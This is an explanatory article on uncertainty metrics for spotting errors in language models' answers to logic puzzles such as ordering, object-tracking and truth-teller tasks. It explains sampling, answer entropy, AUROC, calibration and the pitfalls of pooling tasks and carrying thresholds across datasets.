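# Uncertainty Metrics for Detecting Errors in Multi-Step Logical Reasoning by Language Models

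## The puzzles, the sampling procedure and the idea of an uncertainty metric

Many people now use language models, programs that write text piece by piece, for problems that take several steps of reasoning. One mistake can make the final answer wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. An uncertainty metric is a number, computed from the model's outputs without knowing the correct answer, that should be higher when the model's answer is more likely to be wrong. Logic puzzles are useful for testing such metrics because each puzzle has exactly one solution, so researchers can check whether the metric was higher for wrong answers.

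An example puzzle involves five boats in a race: the Heron, the Kestrel, the Plover, the Swift and the Tern. The Kestrel finished ahead of the Plover. The Tern finished last. The Swift finished second. The Heron finished behind the Plover. Which boat finished third?

If a model is sampled five times, with each sample being one complete response drawn at random, it might answer Plover, Plover, Heron, Plover and Kestrel. Somebody who has not solved the puzzle can tell that at least two of these answers are wrong, because only one boat came third. The majority answer, meaning the most common one, is Plover, and its agreement share is three fifths, or 0.6. That looks like a reason to double-check, and five identical answers would look more reassuring, but how far to trust either impression is an empirical question. A model that misreads one clue the same way every time will return the same wrong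 boat five times, and the error can't be detected from the list of answers alone.

A simpler idea would be to tell the model to decline to answer when it is unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this with 11 frontier models on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models were told they could decline, and that a right answer would score one point while a wrong one would lose up to 100. They typically declined less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the answers wrong. The paper also shows that if a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses λ and declining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ). With a penalty of 4, that threshold is 80%. Applying this rule requires a usable estimate of that probability, and the models did not act as if they had one.

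### Three kinds of puzzle

The boat race is a logical deduction puzzle, in which the solver uses clues about an order to work out who or what stands where. The Swift and the Tern have fixed places, which leaves first, third and fourth open. The Kestrel beat the Plover and the Plover beat the Heron, so the Kestrel came first, the Plover third and the Heron fourth. Three objects allow 6 possible orders, five allow 120 and seven allow 5,040, which gives some idea of why versions with more objects are harder.

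In an object tracking puzzle, the solver works out who holds what after a series of swaps. Suppose Omar holds a key, Priya a coin and Sam a button. Omar and Priya swap, then Priya and Sam, then Omar and Sam. What does Priya hold at the end? After the first swap, Omar has the coin and Priya the key. After the second, Priya has the button and Sam the key. The last swap doesn't involve Priya, so the answer is the button. Each step is easy, but the solver has to get all of them right and in order.

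In a truth-teller puzzle, each person after the first says whether the previous person lies or tells the truth. For example, Ines tells the truth. Karl says Ines lies. Mona says Karl lies. Ravi says Mona tells the truth. Pia says Ravi lies. Does Pia tell the truth? Karl's statement is false, so Karl lies. That makes Mona's statement true, and Ravi's true as well, so Pia's is false and the answer is no. A quicker method is to count the statements that say "lies", because each one makes the speaker's status the opposite of the previous person's, while "tells the truth" keeps it the same. This puzzle has three, an odd number, so Pia's status is the opposite of Ines's and she lies.

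The standard versions of all three come from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that Suzgun and colleagues assembled in 2022 from BIG-Bench, a much larger collection of community-contributed tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they kept 23 tasks that had more than 100 examples and a simple scoring rule, and on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. They then drew up to 250 questions at random from each task, for 6,511 in total. Logical deduction and object tracking each come in versions with three, five and seven objects. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) lists these versions separately, for a total of 27 tasks.

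*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) reprints a typical three-object deduction question, in which three coloured books sit on a shelf and the options are three lettered statements about which book is leftmost. The tracking questions also have lettered options. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the tracking task to test error-detection scores. In its description, N people hold N different objects, N pairwise swaps follow, and the model has to identify what one named person holds at the end. Random guessing is therefore right a third of the time with three objects, a fifth with five and a seventh with seven.

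The truth-teller task in BIG-Bench Hard is called Web of Lies. Each answer is yes or no, so guessing gets half of the questions right. *LiveBench* (2024) explains that the first sentence of a puzzle states whether one person lies or tells the truth, and in each later sentence a new person makes a claim about the previous person.

### Tokens, traces and temperature

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, z, and a formula converts these scores into probabilities:

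p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. In shorter notation, p_i ∝ exp(z_i/T), where T is the temperature, which the user sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

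Suppose the model is about to name the boat and has only three candidate tokens, with scores of 2 for Plover, 1 for Heron and 0 for Kestrel.

| Temperature | Plover | Heron | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Raising the temperature makes the top token less dominant but never changes the order of the three. Plover is about 7.4 times as likely as Heron at a temperature of 0.5, 2.7 times at 1 and 1.6 times at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Practitioners call this limit greedy decoding and write it as temperature 0, although the formula would then divide by zero. Repeating a greedy run should produce the same text, so agreement among greedy responses gives no information about whether the answer is right.

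Models usually write a reasoning trace before they name the boat. The trace is the intermediate text in which they go through the clues or the swaps, and a sample contains both the trace and the final answer. Traces greatly affect accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that when Suzgun and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex model write out its steps in 2022, it outperformed the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks.

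Sampling a trace also involves many random choices. If a trace has 200 tokens and the top token has a probability of 99% at every position, the chance that a sample follows the top token throughout is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. So even when each token is nearly certain, most samples will differ from the top-token text somewhere. Many of these differences are harmless rewordings, but others are errors, such as a misplaced boat or an omitted swap. Such an error can carry through to the final answer because the model generates each new token from the text it has already written.

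### Four places to look for a score

With several samples in hand, or sometimes just one, there are four sources from which to build an uncertainty metric.

- Final answers: the more the samples disagree about which boat came third, the higher the score.
- Whole texts: the less the samples resemble each other in wording or meaning, reasoning included, the higher the score.
- Token probabilities: the more evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens while writing, the higher the score.
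- Stated confidence: the user asks the model how likely it is to be right, and a lower reply gives a higher score.

These sources differ in how much computation and what access they require. Using final answers or whole texts requires repeated sampling, but access only to the text. Token probabilities can come from a single response if the model's operator exposes them. Stated confidence takes one extra question. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, group existing methods similarly and add one more family, which trains a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while producing each token. They regard repeated sampling as requiring too much computation to be practical for models that write thousands of tokens per answer. They also warn that a long chain of steps can leave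 a model overconfident in a conclusion based on flawed logic.

In their own experiment, Khanmohammadi and colleagues collected 347,496 traces from six open models with roughly 4 to 33 billion parameters, and compared more than ten methods that work from a single trace. Even the best at separating right from wrong answers, a text classifier that read the whole trace, reached an AUROC of only 0.672. This means it had roughly a 67% chance of rating a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, where guessing would give 50%. The score is an average over six test sets, of which BIG-Bench Hard was one, so it is weak evidence about the three puzzles in particular. They also used greedy decoding, with one response per question, so their data cannot show how much agreement among samples would have helped.

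### Which models still make enough mistakes

Testing a metric requires a decent number of both right and wrong answers, and wrong ones have become hard to get on BIG-Bench Hard. *LiveBench* reports near-perfect scores on the truth-teller task in October 2022, and *SUPERNOVA* (2026) says most modern models have saturated the whole benchmark. *LiveBench* also mentions concerns that BIG-Bench tasks leaked into GPT-4's training data. If a model recalls an answer from training, we learn little about the errors it makes when it has to work the answer out.

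Two papers give separate scores for each puzzle. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) covers two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, cover GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, and QwQ-32B, an open model from early 2025 that writes long reasoning traces. Their paper also tests both models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces every BIG-Bench Hard task with a much harder one that tests a similar skill. The table gives accuracy in percent. The scores for the two small models are from before the extra training that their paper studies, and those for the other two are from when they reasoned in ordinary language.

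| Task | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 67.2 | 95.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 40.4 | 67.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 31.2 | 37.8 | 88.8 | 99.2 |
| Object tracking, 3 objects | 60.8 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Object tracking, 5 objects | 36.8 | 95.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Object tracking, 7 objects | 27.6 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
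| Truth-teller | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 92.8 |
| Extra Hard: object tracking | – | – | 29.5 | 41.5 |
| Extra Hard: truth-teller | – | – | 33.5 | 58.0 |
| Extra Hard: logic grids | – | – | 38.0 | 44.5 |

Some of these cells contain very few errors, which is hard to see from the percentages. Each original version has 250 questions. Qwen2.5-3B gets 172 of the seven-object deduction questions and 181 of the seven-object tracking questions wrong, but it misses only one truth-teller question, so a metric's score on that task would depend entirely on where it ranked that one answer. QwQ-32B makes 18 errors on the truth-teller task, two on seven-object deduction and none on tracking. None of the four models makes enough errors on all three original puzzles to compare the puzzles fairly. If a researcher used a small model for tracking and a large one for truth-tellers, they couldn't tell whether a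 difference came from the puzzle or the model.

Some of the errors may also have little to do with logic. Qwen3-4B does worse with three swapped objects than with seven, which is hard to explain by the difficulty of the puzzles and may reflect how it formats its answers. Jiang and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers, so a few of the 18 truth-teller errors could be grading mistakes.

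The harder successors produce enough errors. At 200 questions per task, GPT-4o and QwQ-32B make between 84 and 141 errors on each of the three Extra Hard tasks in the table, and also get a good number right. However, Jiang and colleagues capped responses at 16,000 tokens, so some wrong answers on the longest puzzles may be unfinished ones. These are trivial to detect and would make any metric that picks them up look better than it is. The largest and smallest of Google's newer open Gemma 4 models also give a workable mix of right and wrong answers. The largest, with 31 billion parameters, scores about 74% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard as a whole, and the smallest about 22%.

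Other successors let researchers adjust the difficulty. *LiveBench* introduced a second version of the truth-teller task with extra people whose statements lead to dead ends, and with people identified only by their location, such as the person at the museum. Knights-and-knaves puzzles also remove the fixed starting point. For example, Ada might say that Bo is a liar, while Bo says that both of them are liars. If Bo were truthful, Bo would be a liar, so Bo must be lying and Ada is truthful. Two people allow four combinations of truth-tellers and liars, and seven people allow 128.

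Mohamadi and colleagues trained the very small model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 such puzzles with five to seven people, and it still answered about 15% wrongly, which would mean about 1,500 errors on their full set of 10,000 test puzzles. When they trained the same model with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it learned to decline about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. So even a model this small can learn, to some extent, which puzzles it is likely to get wrong, though this took dedicated training.

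Logic grids extend the ordering puzzle by giving each house in a row several attributes, and their clues allow exactly one arrangement. *ARBOR* (2026) uses 1,000 of these puzzles from the ZebraLogic collection to locate the point where a model's reasoning fails. The puzzles come in 25 sizes, from 2×2 to 6×6, with 40 of each size, so a researcher can look for the size at which a model fails about half the time.

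Puzzles can also be too hard for testing an uncertainty metric, which requires both right and wrong answers. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each attempted 200 puzzles from each of three very hard sets (an extreme form of Sudoku, a snowflake-shaped variant and large mazes) and solved none. By October, the frontier models in the same paper were solving hard snowflake puzzles almost every time, though these came from a different version of the puzzle generator. On the mazes, they still made two kinds of error. Some paths were valid but longer than necessary, and some grids were malformed, usually with a row one character short. A length check catches the short row, but an overlong path looks correct until a shorter one is found.

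## How to tell whether a metric detects errors

Suppose we sample five answers from a model for each of ten puzzles, and the majority answer is right for seven puzzles and wrong for three. The uncertainty metric is answer entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the fraction of samples that give a particular answer and the sum runs over the different answers. It is 0 when all five samples agree, 0.50 when they split four to one, and 0.67 when they split three to two.

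| Answer entropy | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Entropy provides some information about errors here, since one answer in six is wrong when the samples agree and one in two when they don't. How useful that information is depends on what it is used for, and researchers use several measures of usefulness that can rank the same metrics differently.

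### Ranking wrong answers above right ones

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged at each threshold against the share of right answers flagged by mistake.

Three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs. A pair scores one point if the wrong answer has the higher entropy and half a point if the two tie. The wrong answer with entropy 0 ties with five right answers and is below two, which gives 2.5 points. The one at 0.50 is above five, ties with one and is below one, for 5.5 points. The one at 0.67 is above six and ties with one, for 6.5. The total is 14.5 out of 21, so the AUROC is 0.69.

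Ties make up a third of these pairs, so the half-point convention has a large effect. The result would be 0.52 if ties counted for nothing and 0.86 if they counted in full. Coarse scores produce many ties, and stated confidence is often coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B's stated confidences on a sentiment task cluster on a few values, which leaves few usable thresholds.

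### Answering only the puzzles that look safe

The risk-coverage curve shows how many errors remain after a user sets the doubtful answers aside, which AUROC does not measure. Coverage is the fraction of answers the user keeps, starting with the least uncertain, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Keeping only the unanimous answers gives 60% coverage and 17% risk. Adding those with entropy 0.50 gives 80% coverage and 25% risk, and keeping everything gives 30% risk. No entropy threshold gives a risk below 17%, because the unanimous wrong answer has the same entropy as the five unanimous right ones.

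The area under this curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains. It puts a great deal of weight on the answers ranked safest. Among ten ranked answers, moving an error from first place to second lowers the area by 0.1, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects to this and proposes counting the accepted errors as a share of all answers, not just the accepted ones. Every one-place move then has the same effect. The area under the new curve is

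(1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the model's accuracy. For the ten puzzles it comes to 0.11, against 0.15 for random scores. The formula also shows that a more accurate model gets a better area at the same AUROC, so the area is a poor way to compare metrics across models.

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, adjusts for accuracy by placing the metric between random ordering and perfect ordering:

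PRR = (A_metric − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) uses a version in which A is the accuracy of the r safest answers, averaged over every r from one to the total number of answers. With ties broken at random, A for the ten puzzles is 0.796 for entropy, 0.700 for random ordering and 0.935 for perfect ordering, so the PRR is 0.41. A PRR of zero means the metric does no better than chance, and a negative PRR means it does worse.

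Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, prefer PRR because it also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations or summaries. AUROC would need an arbitrary cut-off between good and bad in those cases. A logic puzzle with one solution needs no such cut-off, so AUROC is a reasonable default there.

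### Whether the numbers mean what they say

The declining rule from Mohamadi and colleagues, which is to answer only above 80%, requires a probability, not just a ranking. Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score both test probabilities, and lower is better for both. ECE sorts answers into bins by their predicted probability of being right, takes the gap between the average probability and the actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that the Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

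Entropy isn't a probability, but the agreement share can be used as one. In the ten puzzles, the share is 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6. Answers are right 83% of the time when the share is 1.0 and 50% of the time at each of the other two values. The gaps between share and accuracy are therefore 0.167, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.18. The table compares the agreement share with two invented scores for the same ten answers.

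| Probability assigned | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 for each right answer, 0.85 for each wrong one | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but can't detect any errors. The last score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it gives 0.85 to three answers that are all wrong, and anyone who read 0.85 as the probability of being correct would accept them. The Brier score is nearly the same for all three scores, and slightly better for the constant one.

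Poor calibration is less serious than poor ranking because it can be repaired. With some marked puzzles, a researcher can map 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, which fixes the calibration without changing the order. Vashurin and colleagues do this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses the order of the scores. No such mapping can fix the constant score, because the result would still be constant. Ranking is therefore the property to check first. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 146 papers on predicting correctness and found that 81 report only ranking measures. Readers of those 81 can't tell whether the scores would work as probabilities.

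### What counts as an error, and how many there are

So far the label has been whether the majority answer is right. A researcher could instead label whether a single sample's answer is right. On the puzzle where three of the five samples are right, the majority answer is right, but a sample picked at random is wrong two times in five. The appropriate label depends on which answer the user will see.

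A third option is to count a puzzle as correct only if every sample is right. This raises the AUROC on the ten puzzles from 0.69 to 0.90, with the same model and metric. When samples disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the four puzzles with non-zero entropy automatically count as failures. Only the puzzle with a unanimous wrong answer still tests the metric. The AUROC of 0.90 therefore mostly follows from the definition of failure, and it is not comparable with an AUROC for majority answers.

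Marking can also go wrong, for example when a program marks a correct answer as wrong because the model wrote the name of the boat instead of the option's letter. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that if such mistakes are unrelated to the metric, they move the measured AUROC towards 0.5 but should not change the order of the metrics. Mistakes can change the order if they depend on something that also affects the metric, such as the length of the response.

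The scarcity of errors from strong models also makes AUROC imprecise. If a metric is worthless and its scores have no ties, AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((w + r + 1) / (12wr))

where w and r are the numbers of wrong and right answers. With QwQ-32B's two errors on seven-object deduction, the standard deviation is 0.2. A worthless metric would reach 0.8 or more about one time in twelve. On its 18 truth-teller errors, a worthless metric would land between 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of cases. GPT-4o's 133 errors on 200 Extra Hard truth-teller puzzles narrow that range to about 0.41 to 0.59, so even there a measured 0.57 is no evidence that a metric works.

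When the sample is small, the way the AUROC is computed can also change which method ranks first. On a set of 30 long-form questions, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that one detection method ranks first with an AUROC of 0.731, averaged over separate portions of the data. When a single AUROC is computed over all 30 questions, that method drops to 0.688 and another leads with 0.728.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

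Pooling several kinds of puzzle to get more errors, then computing one AUROC, can make a metric look good even when it detects no errors. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 10 of 100 truth-teller puzzles wrong and 70 of 100 tracking puzzles wrong.

| Task | Entropy 0 | Entropy 0.50 | Entropy 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | 45 right, 5 wrong | 45 right, 5 wrong | none |
| Object tracking | none | 15 right, 35 wrong | 15 right, 35 wrong |

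Within each task, the error rate is the same at both entropy levels, so each task's AUROC is exactly 0.5. Pooling the tasks gives 80 wrong and 120 right answers, or 9,600 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 3,000 pairs, both answers come from the same task, and these pairs average 0.5. Another 6,300 pair a wrong tracking answer with a right truth-teller answer, and these average 0.875 because tracking answers tend to have higher entropy. The last 300 pair a wrong truth-teller answer with a right tracking answer and average 0.125. The average over all 9,600 pairs is the pooled AUROC, 0.73.

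Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the same arithmetic as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between

Here λ is the fraction of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group, which is 0.31 in the example. If the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard all had the same size and error rate, λ would be 1/23, or about 4%, and the pooled figure would depend almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks.

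*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tests predictions of whether AI agents will succeed at tasks from several benchmarks. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark reaches an AUROC of 0.806, although this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Part of that score comes from differences between the agents, since giving every task the same difficulty reaches 0.715.

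Pooling answers from different tasks can also reverse a comparison between two metrics. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) reanalysed 11,019 saved answers from the LM-Polygraph benchmark, covering four question-answering tasks and 35 uncertainty metrics. In one half of the data, they found 239 pairs of metrics in which the same metric did better on all four tasks. For 66 of these pairs, the other metric did better on some mixture of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when they replaced each score with its rank within its own task, which suggests that differences in scale between tasks caused them. Many reversals also depended on how the answers were marked. Of 62 reversals found in the other half of the data, only 13 also appeared in this half under all three marking schemes they tried.

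Combining groups can also lower the AUROC. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) combined two simulated sets of patients with an AUROC of 0.7 each and got 0.85, but with other proportions of cancer cases the combined AUROC fell below 0.7. Combining different logic puzzles could easily lower it too. With five samples, the entropy of a yes-or-no truth-teller puzzle can't exceed 0.67, while that of a seven-object tracking puzzle can reach 1.61 if every sample names a different object. QwQ-32B makes more errors on truth-tellers than on tracking, so the task with more errors has the lower maximum entropy.

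The AUROC should therefore be computed separately for each puzzle type and then averaged. In the invented example that average is 0.5, which is correct for a metric that can't find errors in either task. The pooled AUROC is useful, as Movahhedrad and colleagues note, when one queue will contain a known mix of tasks and a reviewer wants to see the likeliest errors first. Each task also needs a minimum amount of data to be included in the average. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) includes a patient group only if it has at least 30 pairs of positive and negative cases. This rule is too lenient for a near-perfect model, because just two errors and 248 correct answers make 496 pairs. A minimum number of errors would be safer.

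### Choosing between answers to the same puzzle

Individual puzzles also differ in difficulty, which causes the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a certainty of 1. Only one response to the second is right, and all ten have a certainty of 0. The AUROC over all twenty responses is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. Certainty can therefore be used to tell which question the model is likely to get wrong, but not to choose among the responses to that question.

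Answer entropy is one number for the whole set of samples, so it can't favour one response over another. A score that differs from sample to sample might, and testing this requires comparing right and wrong responses to the same question. Zhou and colleagues did so for four scores based on token probabilities, using five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For every model, all four scores were better at telling questions apart than at telling apart responses to the same question. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance at telling right from wrong responses to the same question.

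In Bulut's data, problem difficulty alone predicts correctness well. On 192,315 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, predicting each response's correctness from the success of other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873, without using the response's text. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of detector that uses a model's hidden states after four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts.

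If a study has only one response per question, λ in Bulut's formula is zero and no two responses to the same question can be compared. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had only one response per question, so their best detector may have been detecting flaws in the reasoning or just hard questions.

A score that is perfectly calibrated across questions can still be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and assigns those probabilities to its answers. The paper's experiments, which included 20 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, used confidence scores to weight the votes of different samples. The gain from weighting depended on how well each score separated right from wrong responses within a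 question, not on its calibration error. Good separation doesn't guarantee a right final answer, however. Zhou and colleagues point out that if four samples share a wrong answer with weight 1 each, and the only right sample has weight 2, the separation is perfect but the wrong answer wins by four to two.

### Carrying a threshold to another dataset

To act on a metric, a user has to pick a threshold, usually with a dataset whose answers are known. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well such thresholds carry over to other questions. For 19 metrics and two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, they used 500 questions to set thresholds that would catch a target share of the wrong answers. They then measured the gap between the target and the share actually caught on 1,000 trivia questions, averaged over all targets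 from 0 to 100%. The table gives that gap in percentage points for Llama-3-8B.

| Metric | Set on other trivia questions | Set on search-engine questions | Set on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Most metrics did well when both sets of questions came from the same source, but only four of the 19, including semantic entropy, stayed within 10 points for both models and all three sources. AUROC wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a metric can rank answers well within each dataset even if its scores are higher overall on one dataset than on another.

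Thresholds chosen on one dataset don't always work on another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets thresholds meant to keep the error rate below a limit. When a threshold from one multiple-choice test was used on another, the share of answers accepted fell from 69.5% to 28.8% for one model and to zero for two others. But in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds from one set of long factual texts kept the error rate on another set roughly on target. Methods that convert scores to probabilities can also do poorly on new data. One conversion in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had a low calibration error on the data it came from but did worse than the raw token probabilities on a different mathematics dataset.

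A threshold chosen on one of the three puzzle types can fail on another, although none of these studies tested this. Suppose a user studies seven-object tracking with five samples per puzzle and decides to flag any answer with an entropy above 0.8. On truth-teller puzzles, the entropy of five samples can't exceed 0.67, so the rule would miss every wrong answer.

Flagging a fixed fraction of answers avoids this mismatch of scale, and *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) recommends it for comparing methods. However, it doesn't keep the error rate steady across tasks. Out of 250 answers on each task, Qwen2.5-3B got one wrong on the truth-teller task and 181 wrong on seven-object tracking. Flagging the most uncertain fifth of each set would flag at least 49 right answers on the first task and leave at least 131 wrong ones among the 200 unflagged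 answers on the second.

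## Agreement among final answers

The simplest uncertainty metrics ignore the reasoning traces and compare only the final answers. They build on self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make answers more accurate. It samples several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. Researchers then began to use the share of samples that gave that answer as a measure of confidence. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) calls this the most common confidence score for repeated samples and credits it to Lyu and colleagues. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that developers now use it to decide when to decline a question, draw more samples or pass the question to another model.

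### Four measures of disagreement

Suppose a program has read the final answer from each of n samples. Let n₁ be the number of samples that give the most common answer and n₂ the number that give the runner-up. Four measures summarise the split:

- The agreement share is n₁/n.
- The margin is (n₁ − n₂)/n, with n₂ = 0 if all samples agree.
- The number of distinct answers is a plain count.
- Answer entropy is −Σ p ln p, as before.

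| Split of five samples | Agreement share | Margin | Distinct answers | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.95 |

A high share or margin means low uncertainty, so both must be reversed before they can serve as uncertainty metrics. All four measures rank 5–0 as the least uncertain split, but they rank the other splits differently. The number of distinct answers is the same for 4–1 and 3–2, and the agreement share is the same for 3–2 and 3–1–1. Margin ranks 3–2 as more uncertain than 3–1–1 because the runner-up is only one vote behind, while entropy ranks 3–1–1 as more uncertain because the votes are spread over more answers.

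There is no general reason to prefer margin or entropy, because which one orders the splits better depends on how often the model is wrong and how its errors are distributed. Suppose that in a seven-object tracking puzzle, each sample is right half the time and otherwise names one of the six wrong objects at random. The majority answer is then wrong in 16% of 3–2 splits but only 7% of 3–1–1 splits. Two random errors rarely land on the same object, so a runner-up with two votes has a fair chance of being right. Margin correctly ranks the 3–2 split as riskier, but entropy doesn't. If samples are right only 20% of the time, the two splits are about equally risky, at 68% and 67%. Real errors also aren't random, since leaving out a particular swap always leads to the same wrong object.

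With five samples, all four measures are also noisy. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that if a model gives an answer with probability p, the observed fraction over n samples has variance p(1 − p)/n. A model that answers Plover 80% of the time will give that answer in all five samples in about a third of runs. More samples reduce this noise, but they don't help detect an error the model makes every time.

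Researchers sometimes give each sample its own score, the fraction of all samples with the same answer. In a 4–1 split, the four matching samples score 0.8 and the other one scores 0.2. For any given puzzle, the highest-scoring answer is always the one that would win a vote, so when the majority is wrong, a correct sample scores lower than the majority. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses this score with 16 samples per problem and has to break many ties at random, because the score can take only 16 values.

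### Yes-or-no puzzles

Agreement share, margin and entropy rank truth-teller puzzles with two possible answers in the same order, with the same ties. If the share of the winning answer is s, the margin is 2s − 1 and the entropy is −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s). As s rises from its minimum of one half to 1, the margin rises and the entropy falls. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve depend only on the ranking, so they must be identical for all three measures. If a paper reports that entropy outperforms agreement share on a yes-or-no task, the most likely reason is that some responses contained neither yes nor no and the program counted them as a third answer.

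Unlike the other measures, the number of distinct answers does not distinguish a 4–1 split from a 3–2 split. The measures can also differ in calibration. In a 4–1 split, the most common answer has a share of 0.8 and a margin of 0.6 over the other answer, and at most one of these values can match how often the most common answer is right.

Having only two options also limits how high the AUROC can go. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, derives a ceiling for models that either know an answer or guess at random. Suppose a model knows the answer to half of the truth-teller puzzles and guesses the rest. It gets 75% right, and a third of those right answers are lucky guesses. An ideal metric would rank every known answer as safer than every wrong one, but nothing in the output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those comparisons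 come out at chance. The highest possible AUROC is 1 − ½ × ⅓, or 0.83. In general,

ceiling = 1 − ½ · (1 − K) · c / a, with K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

where a is the accuracy, c is the chance of guessing right and K is the fraction of questions the model knows. With seven objects and the same 75% accuracy, the ceiling is 0.97. An AUROC of 0.80 would therefore be close to the limit on truth-tellers and well below it on object tracking.

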